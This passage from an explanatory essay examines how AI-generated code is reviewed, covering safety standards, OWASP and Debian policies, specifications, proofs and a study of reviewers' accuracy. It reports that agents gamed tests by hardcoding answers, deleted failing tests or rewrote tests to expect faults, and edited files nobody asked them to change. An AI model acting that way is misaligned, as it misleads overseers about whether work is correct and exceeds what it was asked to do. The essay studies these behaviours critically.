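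That allowance was designed for older generators, which turn an engineer's diagram into code in a fixed way. Parasoft, which sells code-checking tools, reports that MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as human-written code, because models don't guarantee consistent output as those generators do. It adds that this code needs automated analysis, peer review and tests of its individual parts. This is a vendor's account, but the distinction is reasonable, because an engineer can examine a fixed generator once and then rely on it repeatedly.

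Giving models a condensed version of the MISRA rules can make them follow the rules more closely. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models on 26 C++ programming tasks, with 20 runs of each, before and after supplying the condensed rules, and used an automated checker to count violations. Fewer violations would leave a reviewer with less to object to, but a low count is weak evidence that the code does what it should.

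Umer (2025) notes in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* that DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, requires a well-defined coding standard such as MISRA C++. Teams are also expected to trace code to the requirements it serves and verify that it meets them. The more severe the possible consequences of a failure, the more checks are required, and for the most dangerous software, someone other than the author must perform many of them.

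IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, also classifies software by the harm it could cause. For software that could contribute to death or serious injury, the team must set criteria for checking each unit of code, including its fault handling and boundary conditions where they apply.

These duties address the main difficulty with the refund function, which is that the policy isn't in the code. If the shop followed a similar process, it would have to record a link from the ninth line to the requirement "up to and including day 30", and somebody would have to test day 30. The duties apply whether a person or a model wrote the line.

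It can still be hard to judge whether a test covers a requirement. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) asked two people to label 25 pull requests according to whether the evidence submitted matched the kind of work done, such as a test of each changed function. The raters' agreement score was only 0.154, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An automated tool, based mostly on a language model's judgments, matched the final labels between 4% and 60% of the time, depending on the kind of evidence. These were ordinary pull requests, which seldom have the formal links that an aircraft project keeps. A rule that evidence must match the change is therefore hard to apply unless the team records what each test is meant to check.

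### Must a person review the code?

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, takes the strictest position in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. It says that teams should not deploy generated code unless a person has reviewed and approved it, and that an AI reviewer's approval does not replace a person's. A named developer should own each change, and whoever approves it should understand it first. OWASP also advises reading every file in an agent's pull request, because agents often edit files that nobody asked them to change.

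The operating system project Debian voted on eight proposals on AI-assisted work in August 2026. Under the winning text of its *General Resolution* (2026), Debian expects contributors to "understand, review, test" and, where appropriate, modify such work before submitting it. It encourages but does not require them to disclose AI use. That text beat a proposal with stricter conditions, including mandatory disclosure, by 203 votes to 148. A proposed ban lost by a wide margin. Supporters of the ban had argued that newcomers who submit a model's output strain the volunteers who review it.

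Newman and colleagues describe both organisations as requiring human review of every pull request. That is close to OWASP's position, but Debian's resolution makes the submitter responsible and doesn't mention a second reader. A second reader matters because Oertel and colleagues found that people miss more faults in code they produced with a model than in code they wrote themselves. Requiring approval also doesn't guarantee that reviewers pay attention. Of the people Newman and colleagues surveyed about using AI reviewers, 46% said that at least half the time they worried they had not looked closely enough themselves.

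Some other organisations set the same standard for all code, while others concentrate human attention where mistakes would do the most harm. Defra, the UK government's environment department, requires AI-written code to pass the same security checks as hand-written code. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Vibe Coding Guide* recommends using AI tools for review, with human reviewers as well, especially for critical projects and sensitive parts of a program. Meta similarly uses a system that approves low-risk changes without a person. Directing review by risk uses limited time better than a rule people don't follow, provided that the team can tell which changes are dangerous. A one-character edit to a dose limit could be far riskier than a thousand new lines on a help page.

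At the other extreme, the security company StrongDM has a team whose rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". According to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), people instead supply specifications, along with scenarios that describe what a user wants to accomplish, and agents write code until it performs well enough. The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents cheated, for instance by writing a function that always returned the answer a narrow test checked for. The team now often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, which makes it harder for the agents to tailor their code to them. A language model estimates how many of the runs through the scenarios would probably satisfy the user.

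The team also built imitations of services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Docs, so it could test the software in thousands of scenarios an hour, far more than people could try by hand. But McCarthy does not report how often the finished software fails, and testing alone becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare.

Suppose a team runs 5,000 scenarios an hour and none fails. As a rule of thumb, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below three divided by the number of runs. It would need three million runs, or 25 days, to show a rate below one in a million, and about 68 years to show a rate below one in a billion. Even then, the scenarios would have to resemble real use, and the model's judgments of them would have to be correct.

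Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that such rules invert how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not prepared for this. If nobody has read the code, an investigator can still ask who approved the specification and scenarios, but that person may have had no chance to see the fault.

### Reading the specification instead of the code

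StrongDM's approach leaves people responsible for saying what the software must do. Several researchers also think reviewers should concentrate on these requirements and let machines check whether the code satisfies them. Some reviewers are already moving in this direction. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% said they now spend more effort verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

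A specification can be an executable example, which a person can read and a computer can run as a test. The refund shop might write:

- The customer places an order on 24 February, in a year that is not a leap year.
- The parcel arrives on 1 March.
- The customer asks for a refund on 31 March and has not had one before.
- The shop owes the customer a refund.

The request comes 30 days after delivery and 35 days after the order. This one example would expose both the original `< 30` fault and the version that counts from the order date. Someone in customer service could confirm it without knowing Python.

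Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI reviewer needs such an outside reference, since otherwise it can only compare the code with itself. He tested this with small functions containing planted faults. Claude found all five familiar programming errors, such as an off-by-one count, every time. Faults that broke a specialist rule were harder to find. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Three of the four AI reviewers missed the swap in all five attempts, and Claude declared the swapped values correct. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule every time.

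Executable examples caught every fault, but they had an unfair advantage because each targeted a fault that Zietsman had planted. The reviewing models are also no longer the newest. In one early run, the functions' descriptions accidentally stated the rules, which gave the AI reviewer something to compare the code with. Writing a rule down may therefore help a reviewer, human or AI, even if nobody turns it into a test.

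However, tests are not always quicker to read than code. At one minute each, Bun's 60,624 tests would take about 1,010 hours to read. Sumner could rely on them without rereading them because people had used and corrected them for years. Tests that an agent writes along with new code have no such history. OWASP warns that agents sometimes make tests pass by deleting the ones that fail or by making tests expect the faulty behaviour. It advises having a person review every change an agent makes to the tests, and writing the tests for security-critical code by hand.

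### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reader

Unlike an example, which tests one case, a proof can cover every possible case. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small, well-studied program checks each step. If the theorem is that a function always meets its specification, a valid proof guarantees this for every order and date the theorem covers. The reader does not need to follow the proof, which may be thousands of lines long.

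The reader does need to understand the theorem, because the checker can't tell whether it expresses what anyone wanted. Suppose a team considers two statements about orders that have arrived and that the shop has not yet refunded. One says that every refund the function grants is on time, meaning no later than day 30 after delivery. The other says that the function grants every request made on time. Each statement is true of some versions of the function and false of others:

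| Version of the function | Every refund it grants is on time | It grants every on-time request |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | True |
| Refuses on day 30 | True | False |
| Counts from the order date | True | False |
| Refuses everyone | True | False |
| Grants every request | False | True |

A model could therefore give a valid proof of the statement in the middle column for three of the four faulty versions. A reviewer who saw "every refund is on time" beside a successful check might well approve the code. Only the two statements together rule out all four.

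A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside it. For example, the theorem may assume that `delivery_date` is the day the parcel arrived, when the warehouse enters the day it left. The proof must also be about the code the shop actually runs, and the compiler and computer must work as expected. These assumptions are usually much shorter than the program, so people can realistically read them, but the checker won't warn a reader who misses one.

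### How well do people judge specifications?

The proposal works only if people notice when a specification is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested whether they do in the July 2026 experiment cited earlier for its finding on poor explanations. Two thirds of the 86 participants were professional developers. Each participant judged ten assertions about what short Python functions return. The researchers told them to assume the functions were correct.

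Older models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era wrote the assertions. Each of the 26 functions had one correct assertion and one that was wrong for at least one valid input. Participants saw some assertions with no comment and others with a comment that described the assertion exactly, was too strict, left something out or was wrong.

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted about half of the assertions they should have rejected. Their average confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict who did better.

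The hardest case involved a function that returns the items two lists have in common, each only once. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but failed when an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of those who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

At the rates in the experiment, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. Suppose a model writes 1,000 assertions and 100 are wrong. Reviewers would accept about 665 of the correct ones and 51 of the wrong ones, so about 7% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, compared with 10% before review. They would also reject about 235 correct assertions.

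Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. Exact comments raised the average time from about 94 seconds to 115. Among the poor comments, only those that left out a condition lowered accuracy compared with exact ones. An incomplete comment may be hard to distrust because everything in it is true.

The experiment doesn't show that people would have done better by reading the code, because no group tried that. The functions were also short and self-contained. Newer models probably write fewer wrong assertions, but a reader still has to find the ones that remain. At work, a reviewer could also run the assertion on a few examples. That would expose many mistakes if the function is correct, but not if the same misunderstanding produced both the function and the assertion.

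Kaufman, Murali and colleagues also asked ten other people to think aloud as they judged assertions about five functions. The participants often looked for counterexamples, but mainly after they had begun to suspect an assertion, so they were less likely to test one that seemed right. Seven of the 12 judgments that involved intuition were wrong.

People did better when they could match each part of an assertion to a part of the written description. Specifications might therefore be easier for people to check if each line matched one part of the description, though the experiment did not test this. The refund rule, for example, could have one line for each condition, in the order and words of the shop's policy: the shop has not already refunded the order, the request comes on or after the day of delivery, and it comes no later than day 30. A reader could then check each line against the policy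 and would be more likely to notice a mistake such as "before day 30" in the last line.
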